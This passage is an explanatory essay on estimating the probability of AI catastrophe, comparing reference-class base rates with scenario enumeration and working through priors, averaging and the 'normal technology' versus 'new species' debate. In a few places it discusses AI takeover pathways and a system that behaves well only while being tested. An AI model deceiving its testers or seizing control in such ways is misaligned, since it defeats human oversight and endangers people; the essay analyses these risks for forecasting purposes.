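# Estimating the Probability of AI Catastrophe from Base Rates and from Scenarios

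## The two methods and the probability rules behind them

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability that artificial intelligence will do humanity very large and possibly permanent harm, by killing a sizeable share of all people, driving the species extinct, or permanently taking control of the future away from humans. AI researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have all published such estimates, often called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, lists figures ranging from under 0.01%, for the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

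There are two main ways to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. One starts from history. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases that seem comparable to AI, and calculates what fraction of them ended badly. That fraction is the base rate, and a probability for the whole outcome taken from it is a top-down estimate. Such an estimate doesn't require explaining how the disaster would unfold. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) used this method with sets of events to which extinction or takeover by superhuman AI might plausibly belong, and it gave far higher odds to AI control of the world than to human extinction.

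The other method is scenario enumeration, which relies entirely on an explanation of how catastrophe could happen. The forecaster describes a pathway, a causal route to catastrophe in which every step must occur. For instance, a company trains a system that has goals the company did not intend, its tests miss the problem, the system gains access to important resources, and people fail to stop it in time. The forecaster assigns each step a probability, combines these into a probability for the pathway, and then combines that with the probabilities of any other pathways.

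### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

People use "catastrophe" for at least four different events. One is mass death, which has no agreed threshold. Another is extinction, which means that no humans remain. The third is permanent loss of human control, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. People could still survive and even prosper after such a loss. The fourth, existential catastrophe, includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as permanent loss of control or a collapse that survivors can never reverse.

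Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than existential catastrophe overall. Mass death and existential catastrophe overlap, but either can occur without the other. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be mass death but not an existential catastrophe. If machines ran a peaceful, wealthy world forever against human wishes, that could be an existential catastrophe even without mass death.

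The probability depends heavily on which event is being estimated, which is why Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, insists that any such probability must account for severity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, shows this clearly because one panel of AI experts answered all the questions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the median by 2050 was 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. The estimates also vary with the date, and assuming rapid progress, the same experts gave 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

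Comparing estimates can mislead readers who overlook how each one defines "catastrophe." In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

A narrow definition can also leave out most of what a worried reader has in mind. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse required world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, under this definition, the group concerned about AI gave 20% by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%.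 An AI takeover that left the economy booming and ten million people alive would not count. A takeover with survivors is plausible. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction seems unlikely.

One person can have several "p(doom)" figures. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% for him, which covers the broader outcome of humanity irreversibly messing up its future in any way within those ten years.

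Estimates can also be hard to compare because they assume different conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two recent estimates of the probability of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these figures who is more pessimistic, because Williams might think regulation very likely and Irving might be thinking of the next century.

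### Probability as a degree of belief

These numbers express beliefs rather than measured frequencies. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) distinguishes two notions of probability. On the frequentist notion, a probability is how often something has happened over many observations, as when 2 in 100 machine parts have failed. On the Bayesian notion, it is the strength of someone's belief, which they should revise by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to measure and an estimate of its probability can only be a belief. A person who says 10% expects the event about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one red ball from an urn of ten.

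This holds for top-down estimates too. A base rate is a real frequency, but applying it to AI is a judgement. Evidence about extinction is also sparse, so, as Beard and colleagues point out, a person's starting belief has an unusually large effect on the estimate. With plentiful evidence, differences between two people's starting beliefs would soon stop mattering much.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the probability at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes his view that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The spread of answers fits that description. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered one identically worded question with everything from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of them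 ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers had a median of 10% and a middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This narrower range shouldn't be read as precision, because Kauk concludes that the models probably echo what people have written. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

Beliefs must still be consistent with the rules of probability. The survey Kauk drew on, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used three versions of its question. The median answer was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and also 5% for this happening within 100 years. It was 10% when the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the narrower event can't be twice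 as likely as the broader one. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's medians are inconsistent.

### Three rules

Three rules cover nearly all the arithmetic in both methods.

The chain rule is for steps that must all happen. The forecaster multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given both, and so on:

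P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the pathway has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 40%, for example, must be the chance of the second step in a world where the first has happened, which may be stranger and more dangerous than ours. If the probabilities are estimated this way, the steps don't need to be independent. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this form.

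A second rule gives the probability of at least one of several events. For two events, the forecaster adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, so as not to count it twice. When the events are independent, there is a shortcut through the chance that none of them happens:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If three independent pathways to catastrophe have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5%, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 18.8%. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 10% (the two 5% pathways occur only when the 10% one does) to 20% (no two occur together).

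The law of total probability combines estimates that hold under different conditions. The forecaster divides the future into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, then weights the estimate for each case by the chance of that case:

P(E) = P(E given S₁) × P(S₁) + P(E given S₂) × P(S₂)

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the probability of a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepted both estimates, treated these as the only two cases and thought rapid progress 25% likely (a figure invented for this example) would get an overall probability of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. Converting it to an unconditional estimate in the same way requires the probability that neither happens and the risk if either does.

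The rules apply to one person's beliefs at one time and need not hold for the medians of a group. For example, Beard and colleagues note that multiplying a group's median probability of superintelligence by its median probability that superintelligence leads to extinction can give a quite different number from the group's median answer when asked directly how likely it is that superintelligence will arise and cause extinction.

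### Why the two methods should agree

Suppose there were exactly 1,000 possible futures, all equally likely, and 60 of them ended in catastrophe. In a perfect reference class, catastrophes would be just as common, so a forecaster using it would estimate a 6% probability from that rate alone.

Working from scenarios takes more steps, because the forecaster estimates each pathway to catastrophe separately. Suppose AI systems escape human control in 100 of the 1,000 futures, and this causes a catastrophe in 40 of them. That pathway adds 10% × 40% = 4%. In 50 futures somebody attacks with an AI-designed pathogen, and 20 of those attacks are catastrophic, which adds 5% × 40% = 2%. Five catastrophic futures appear in both counts, so the forecaster subtracts 0.5%. Another five catastrophes happen in ways that nobody thought to list, so a residual category adds 0.5%. The total is 4 + 2 − 0.5 + 0.5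 = 6%.

The answers match because both forecasters are calculating the same quantity, the share of futures that end in catastrophe, and the rules of probability let them divide it in different ways. So if two real estimates of the same event, by the same date and from the same evidence, differ, at least one has a wrong input or leaves something out. For example, the top-down answer could be 1% because the past cases were safer than AI is and only 10 in 1,000 of them ended badly. The scenario-based answer could be 5.5% because the list of scenarios had no residual category.

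Omissions of that kind are easy to make. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into outcomes that pass through a civilization-scale disaster and outcomes that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. Anyone who models only the disasters in effect gives the other outcomes a probability of zero. Agreement between the two methods does not prove that both were applied correctly. In the example above, a forecaster who forgot both the overlap and the unlisted routes would get 4 + 2 = 6%, which is the correct answer only because the two errors happen to cancel.

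### Two meanings of "top-down"

Engineers use "top-down" in a different sense. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call fault tree analysis "top-down" because the analyst starts from the failure at the top of the diagram and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In their "bottom-up" method, event tree analysis, the analyst starts from an initial mishap and works forwards through its possible consequences.

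Both kinds of tree spell out causal routes and assign probabilities to their parts, so both count here as scenario enumeration. "Top-down" below always means an estimate from reference classes. Engineers commonly call a fault tree top-down, but by this definition it is the opposite.

### What researchers had tried by 2019

Beard and colleagues first published the broadest survey of such calculations in December 2019. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods. They used informal judgement to rate each method on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy and communication. These are the five methods that bear most directly on AI; an asterisk marks a rating in which the reviewers had less confidence.

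| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* | None |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
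| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general |

Top-down estimation appears in the first row, as extrapolation from past frequencies. AI is missing from that row. Yampolskiy had extrapolated from past AI failures but had not put a probability on future ones. Confusingly, the row also includes simple pathway estimates, which multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a laboratory infection times the chance that it escapes and starts a pandemic. Two teams used the same model of that kind for the same risk, but because they chose different inputs, their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

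Fault trees, which join causes through AND and OR gates, have their own row, which does include AI. Bayesian networks are similar but more flexible, and can represent causes that influence one another. The reviewers rated them higher for rigour and much higher for handling uncertainty, but found nobody who had applied one directly to existential risk.

Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. This was also true of a fault tree for AI. A fault tree breaks a large judgement into smaller ones, which may well help, but it does not replace them with data. Beard and colleagues recommended collecting those judgements more carefully, using structured methods like the Delphi technique, in which experts answer over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*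 went through three such rounds in late 2025, though they assessed outcomes far milder than extinction.

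## Turning a reference class into a probability

A top-down estimate needs a set of cases, a count of how many ended badly, and a rule for turning that count into a probability. For AI, all three require a good deal of judgement. No AI system has wiped out a species or seized a country, and according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), there are no historical precedents or even close analogies. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to build reference classes for superhuman AI, but reasoned that several loose analogies could still give a starting point.

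### Choosing cases and counting outcomes

Freitas-Groff chose six classes. One is the arrival of newly capable species, which covers humans, great apes, other primates and invasive mammals. Another is known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks, for which someone has made a partly empirical estimate. A third is governments and corporations, included because an organisation that combines many minds is arguably already a superhuman intelligence. The other three are earlier technologies, AI systems to date, and consumer products with serious defects.

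Getting a probability from a reference class is hard, even if we set aside which class AI belongs to. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives 50%. But perhaps AI will be more like an average great ape. There are eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average is 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%. Dividing the same 50% by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%. All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in how many harmless relatives the forecaster counts alongside humans.

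The probability also depends on which continents the forecaster counts. According to Freitas-Groff's figures, people killed off 62–80% of megafauna on the continents they reached suddenly, Australia and the Americas, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster who expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities might prefer the higher range.

For product defects, it is hard to decide what counts as a bad outcome. The reference class includes both the share of car models recalled within 50 years of production, about 58.5%, and the chance of dying from recalled meat, about 2 in 10 billion on Freitas-Groff's assumptions.

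Using AI systems to date as the reference class required the most extrapolation. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and calculated how often each would produce an incident that killed 8 billion people. At most a few dozen of the recorded incidents involved AI killing anyone, and none of the distributions passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff calls this class uninformative about extinction, which seems right.

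### When nothing has happened yet

Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that people at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of them did, so the observed frequency of extinction is zero, but that doesn't mean the next such technology carries no risk.

The usual way round this is to start with a prior, which is a belief about the true rate p before looking at the cases, and then update it. If the cases are independent and share the same rate, the chance of no disaster in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, so after the update each rate's weight is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of disaster in the next case is the average rate under those weights:

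∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is a special case of Laplace's rule of succession.

The uniform prior belongs to a family of distributions written Beta(*a*, *b*). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that holding a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is like having already seen *a* + *b* cases, of which *a* were disasters. After *n* further cases without a disaster, the estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), or one disaster in two imaginary cases. Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to half a disaster in one case and gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* also recommends the Jeffreys prior where there is too little information to form a better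 one.

Neither prior allows for the possibility that the disaster can't happen. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that every future case will be safe is zero, however long the safe record. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a rule from 1932 that gives this possibility a positive probability. A simple version puts half the prior on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly between zero and one. After n safe cases, the probability that the rate is above zero is 1/(n + 2). If it is above zero, the risk in the next case is also 1/(n + 2), as under Laplace's rule. The overall risk in the next case is the product of the two, 1/(n + 2)².

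Freitas-Groff's 50-year estimates imply 81 threatening inventions on one definition and about seven on another. For those two counts the formulas give:

| Method | n = 7 | n = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior: 1/(n + 2) | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior: 0.5/(n + 1) | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| Half the prior on a rate of zero: 1/(n + 2)² | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| Highest rate that leaves a 1% chance of no disaster: 1 − 0.01^(1/n) | 48.2% | 5.5% |

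With seven cases, the three estimates range from about 1% to 11%, and the cases give us no basis for choosing among the priors. With 81 cases, the estimates differ by only about one percentage point, but the uniform prior still gives about twice the probability that Beta(0.5, 0.5) does. This is because all the disasters in both calculations are imaginary ones added by the prior, and the uniform prior adds twice as many.

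The two Beta priors are less neutral than they look, because both start from a 50% chance of disaster and put half their weight on rates above 50%. Few people would have said, before looking at any history, that a threatening invention is as likely as not to kill everybody, so Freitas-Groff suggests treating these estimates as something like an upper bound. If a forecaster instead started at 1%, with about as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, seven safe inventions would lower the estimate only to 0.6%. It would still depend almost entirely on the prior.

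The table's last row is an upper bound, not an estimate. If the true rate were 48.2%, seven safe inventions in a row would happen 1% of the time, so the record is strong evidence against any higher rate, but it doesn't make 48% a sensible guess. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes the same point about a particle collider. Physicists had put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on its chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, but all of their evidence was consistent with zero risk.

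Winkler and colleagues show how far an upper bound can be from an estimate. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for X-rays. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of patients, gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. When they start from a prior based on the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, their estimate is 0.022%, about 80 times lower than the bound.

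### Risk per year and risk per invention

Some of these figures are risks per year and others are risks per event, so they need converting to the same unit before they can be averaged. A yearly risk r adds up to 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ over t years, which is close to r × t when r is tiny. A risk per event multiplied by the number of events per year gives a risk per year. For instance, Freitas-Groff put the chance that a wartime biological attack kills everyone at 8.7 in 100,000, and counted six such attacks in 200 years. That gives 0.000087 × 6/200, or 2.6 in a million per year, and about 0.013% over 50 years.

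For known extinction threats, the average probability of extinction is 0.0054% over 50 years but 0.12% per event, more than 20 times as much. The 50-year figure is lower mostly because large asteroids and biological wars are rare. If superhuman AI is definitely coming and most of the danger follows soon after its arrival, the per-event figure is the better comparison.

The reference class of newly capable species needs another adjustment, because humans took tens of thousands of years to do their damage. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI moves at the speed of a biological species, in which case the human-based comparisons contribute nothing in the first 50 years. The other half went to the assumption that impact depends on the amount of computation performed. In that case, the whole effect occurs within 50 years, and about a quarter of the megafauna losses occur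 within the first ten.

A record measured in years also doesn't divide naturally into cases. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 10 in 21, or 48%, and shorter trials bring it closer to 50%. To avoid this dependence on trial length, they recommend t/(T + t) as the chance of at least one event in the next t years after T years without one.

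They also warn that the formula overestimates the probability when there is good reason to expect a long wait. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, so the formula gives a 50/(80 + 50) = 38% chance that nuclear weapons will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. The same formula gives a 0.025% chance of extinction from any cause over the same period when applied to the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens*. Neither record contains an extinction. The 38% comes almost entirely from the imaginary event built into the formula, because 80 years of evidence is far too little to outweigh it.

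### Weighting and averaging the classes

Within each class, Freitas-Groff weighted figures equally by default, but gave less weight to near-duplicates and occasionally gave more to a comparison that seemed especially apt. Across classes, newly capable species got the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the others got far less. These weights are based on intuition, and readers can substitute their own in a public spreadsheet.

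Freitas-Groff then took two kinds of average. For extinction within 50 years, the arithmetic mean across all classes is 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.032%.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average of the probabilities. The geometric mean here uses odds, p/(1 − p): multiply the odds together, take the nth root (the cube root for three figures) and convert the result back to a probability. The three megafauna figures, equally weighted, show what happens:

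- Arithmetic: (50% + 6.25% + 0.11%) ÷ 3 = 18.8%
- Geometric: odds of 1, 0.067 and 0.0011 have a geometric mean of 0.042, which is a probability of 4.0%

If the lowest figure were 100 times smaller, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.9%. Small entries have little effect on an arithmetic mean because the large ones make up nearly all of the total. In a geometric mean, dividing any one entry's odds by ten has the same effect whether the entry was large or small, so a few tiny figures can lower the mean greatly. A single zero would make it zero, which is why Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest figure. Several classes have very different arithmetic and geometric means because they mix percentages in the tens with figures below one in a million.

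The right mean to use depends on what the figures represent. If they are rival assumptions and exactly one is correct, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean. If a forecaster sees a one in three chance that AI will affect humans as humans affected megafauna, that possibility alone contributes 50% ÷ 3 = 17% to the total, however low the other figures are.

The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's overall forecasts of the same event, when each knows something the others don't. On resolved forecasting questions, it has tended to be somewhat more accurate than the arithmetic mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes even this use. If two experts say 1% and 10%, it favours the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2%. Anyone pooling base rates with scenario estimates faces the same choice.

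Freitas-Groff's figures look more like rival assumptions than separate expert opinions, because one person compiled them all and many of the species figures reuse the same extinctions. That favours the arithmetic mean of 3.75%, but this mean depends heavily on how much weight the few largest figures get.

### What the exercise found

These results cover the first 50 years. "Control" is the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would come to control, or the closest equivalent available for each reference class.

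| Reference class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Control, arithmetic mean | Control, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | – | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% | 29% |
| Earlier technologies | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% | 9.2% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.14% | 31% | 56% |
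| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% | – | – |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% | 16% | 26% |

Freitas-Groff puts the probability of extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and of AI control of resources anywhere from 5% to 60%, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Although the extinction range is very wide, the risk looks too large to dismiss as far-fetched. But only the comparison between AI and humans among the megafauna gives a probability of extinction around 50% or higher, so a forecaster who wants to go that high on base rates has to rely on it almost exclusively.

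A few of the numbers can't be right. The arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest figure in its stated range, 34.3%. The overall 50-year geometric mean for control, 26%, also looks like a mistake. The same exercise gives 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for the long run, and the species class, at 0.014%, should pull the 50-year mean down to a few per cent. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic. Fixing these errors would not change the main finding that the control figures are much higher than the extinction figures, which surprised Freitas-Groff.

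History explains part of the gap. Technology has transformed the world more than once without ending it. Humans now use about half of the planet's land but have driven only a minority of mammal species to extinction. Organisations have also accumulated a great deal, usually without exterminating anyone, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. Human extinction is much harder to bring about because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments that people inhabit.

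But part of the gap comes from how Freitas-Groff measured control. The extinction columns contain probabilities, while most of the control figures are shares. US government spending equals 44% of the country's GDP, which doesn't mean there is a 44% chance that the government has taken over. An AI certain to run a fifth of the economy, with no chance of running the rest, would score 20%. For earlier technologies, the figure is instead the chance that a major invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did, though writing did so without taking control away from humans.

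Freitas-Groff suggests that existential risk should fall between the extinction and control figures. The lower limit is sound because extinction is one form of existential catastrophe. The upper limit is much less secure, because AI could manage most of the world's resources on people's behalf and leave them better off. In that case, we could infer little about existential risk from a control figure of 60%.

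### The bound on natural extinction risk

Humanity's survival so far also provides a base rate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to cap the estimated risk from all natural causes combined. The cap covers causes nobody has thought of, which any list of hazards would omit.

The model assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and by the same one-in-ten standard, its survival gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year,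 or about 0.006% over 50 years.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which biases the result. If developing science always takes 200,000 years, every species that dates its own fossils will find a long record of survival, however lucky it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. If the time can vary and the extinction rate is high, most species that manage to develop science will do so unusually early and see a short record, so a long record is still evidence of a low rate. In the simplest model, the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if developing science early is close to impossible, which they consider implausible. Fossils provide a separate check, since estimates of the extinction rate for mammal species go up to about 1.8 in a million per year, well below 1 in 87,000.

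The bound is of limited use for a new technology because it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. By his estimate, if one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound.

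The bound shows how much of a claimed risk has to come from something new. A 5% chance of extinction from AI over 50 years is about 0.1% per year, roughly 900 times the 1 in 870,000 figure for nature. Humanity's long survival doesn't support the 5% estimate or count against it, so anyone who believes it needs reasons specific to AI. A young technology's own safety record is also weak evidence. By the same one-in-ten standard, surviving ten years of a new technology rules out only extinction risks above about 21% per year.

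## Which reference class AI belongs to

An estimate based on the megafauna that died out after humans arrived gives a 50% chance of extinction. One based on the 81 threatening inventions that humanity survived gives 0.61%, using the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Both estimates start from counts of past cases, but counting more cases cannot settle which estimate applies to AI.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Hájek (2007) states it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, a single event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and so the event's probability seems to change with how we classify it. For a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, we could use insurers' survival rate for Englishmen of fifty or doctors' rate for tuberculosis patients. Both rates can be accurate, and nothing in either dataset shows which one to use for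 him.

A common way to choose a reference class is to use the narrowest one that still has good data. For a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis who smokes and lives by the sea, that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. Including the other details would match him more closely, but each one leaves fewer cases to count. This method fails for AI because the narrowest class, machines more capable than people, has no members yet.

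The reference class problem still arises if probability is treated as a degree of belief, which is why Hájek's title calls it "your problem too". Someone who is free to believe anything consistent never has to pick a class, but nobody else has a reason to accept their number. Once they accept that beliefs should fit the evidence, they have to decide which evidence is relevant. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. One estimate of the chance of extinction given that AI behaves like past technologies, and a different one given that it behaves like a newly arrived species, can then both be reasonable. The remaining dispute is about how likely each condition is.

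The estimate depends heavily on how much weight each reference class gets. If a forecaster takes the two figures above and gives the megafauna comparison a 1% weight, the total is 1.1%. With a 10% weight, it is 5.5%.

### A technology or a species

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI belongs in the technology class. They expect its effects, like those of electricity or the internet, to be very large but to take decades to arrive, which would leave people time to correct mistakes. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for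 only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool, which predicted sepsis, looked accurate in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that organisations will try AI systems on minor jobs long before trusting them with anything that could cause a catastrophe, and that a system that tends to behave dangerously would fail those early trials.

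This argument is a better guide to AI's effects on jobs than to its effects on safety. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse they rely instead on the precedent of computer security, where teenagers could once bring down major websites and defenders eventually caught up. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects so far look like those of a "normal" technology, but thinks its dangers are not normal, because abilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee. So one person can reasonably put AI in different reference classes for different outcomes.

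Early trials are also weak protection against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. *AI as Normal Technology* treats such deception as an engineering problem and notes that developers can help detect it by inspecting a model's internals and using other AI systems. That may be right, but the history of electricity provides no evidence for it, because generators don't behave differently when they are being inspected.

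The class of technologies is also very mixed. Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, points out that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so a forecaster can't just count technologies and treat AI as a typical one. Restricting the count to threatening inventions helps, but someone still has to decide which inventions were threatening.

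The case for the species class is that humans became dangerous to other animals because they could solve unfamiliar problems, make plans and coordinate, and AI companies are trying to build systems that do the same. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that every earlier technology helped people think or act, whereas AI can do the thinking itself. If general problem-solving gave humans control of the planet, then the arrival of humans is a closer precedent for AI than the dynamo is.

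Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale across species, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. People using AI gain power too, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true only by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in a team of people using it.

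A better objection to the species class is that developers build AI systems and can test them, retrain the aggressive ones and use one system to monitor another. Mammoths had no such control over humans. Humans also evolved to want food and territory, and an AI system need not have either goal. But the comparison becomes more apt if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended.

Even someone who is sure that AI is like a new species has to choose which species to use for the comparison. Other human species, such as Neanderthals, may be the closest match to us, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same resources. Freitas-Groff considered them but excluded them because the evidence was too unclear. By a rough count, *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 species in the genus, and climate change more likely caused most of the other losses.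 The resulting rate of 6% is about a ninth of the megafauna figure.

### The case against using any estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these classes is suitable. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: past frequencies, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record.

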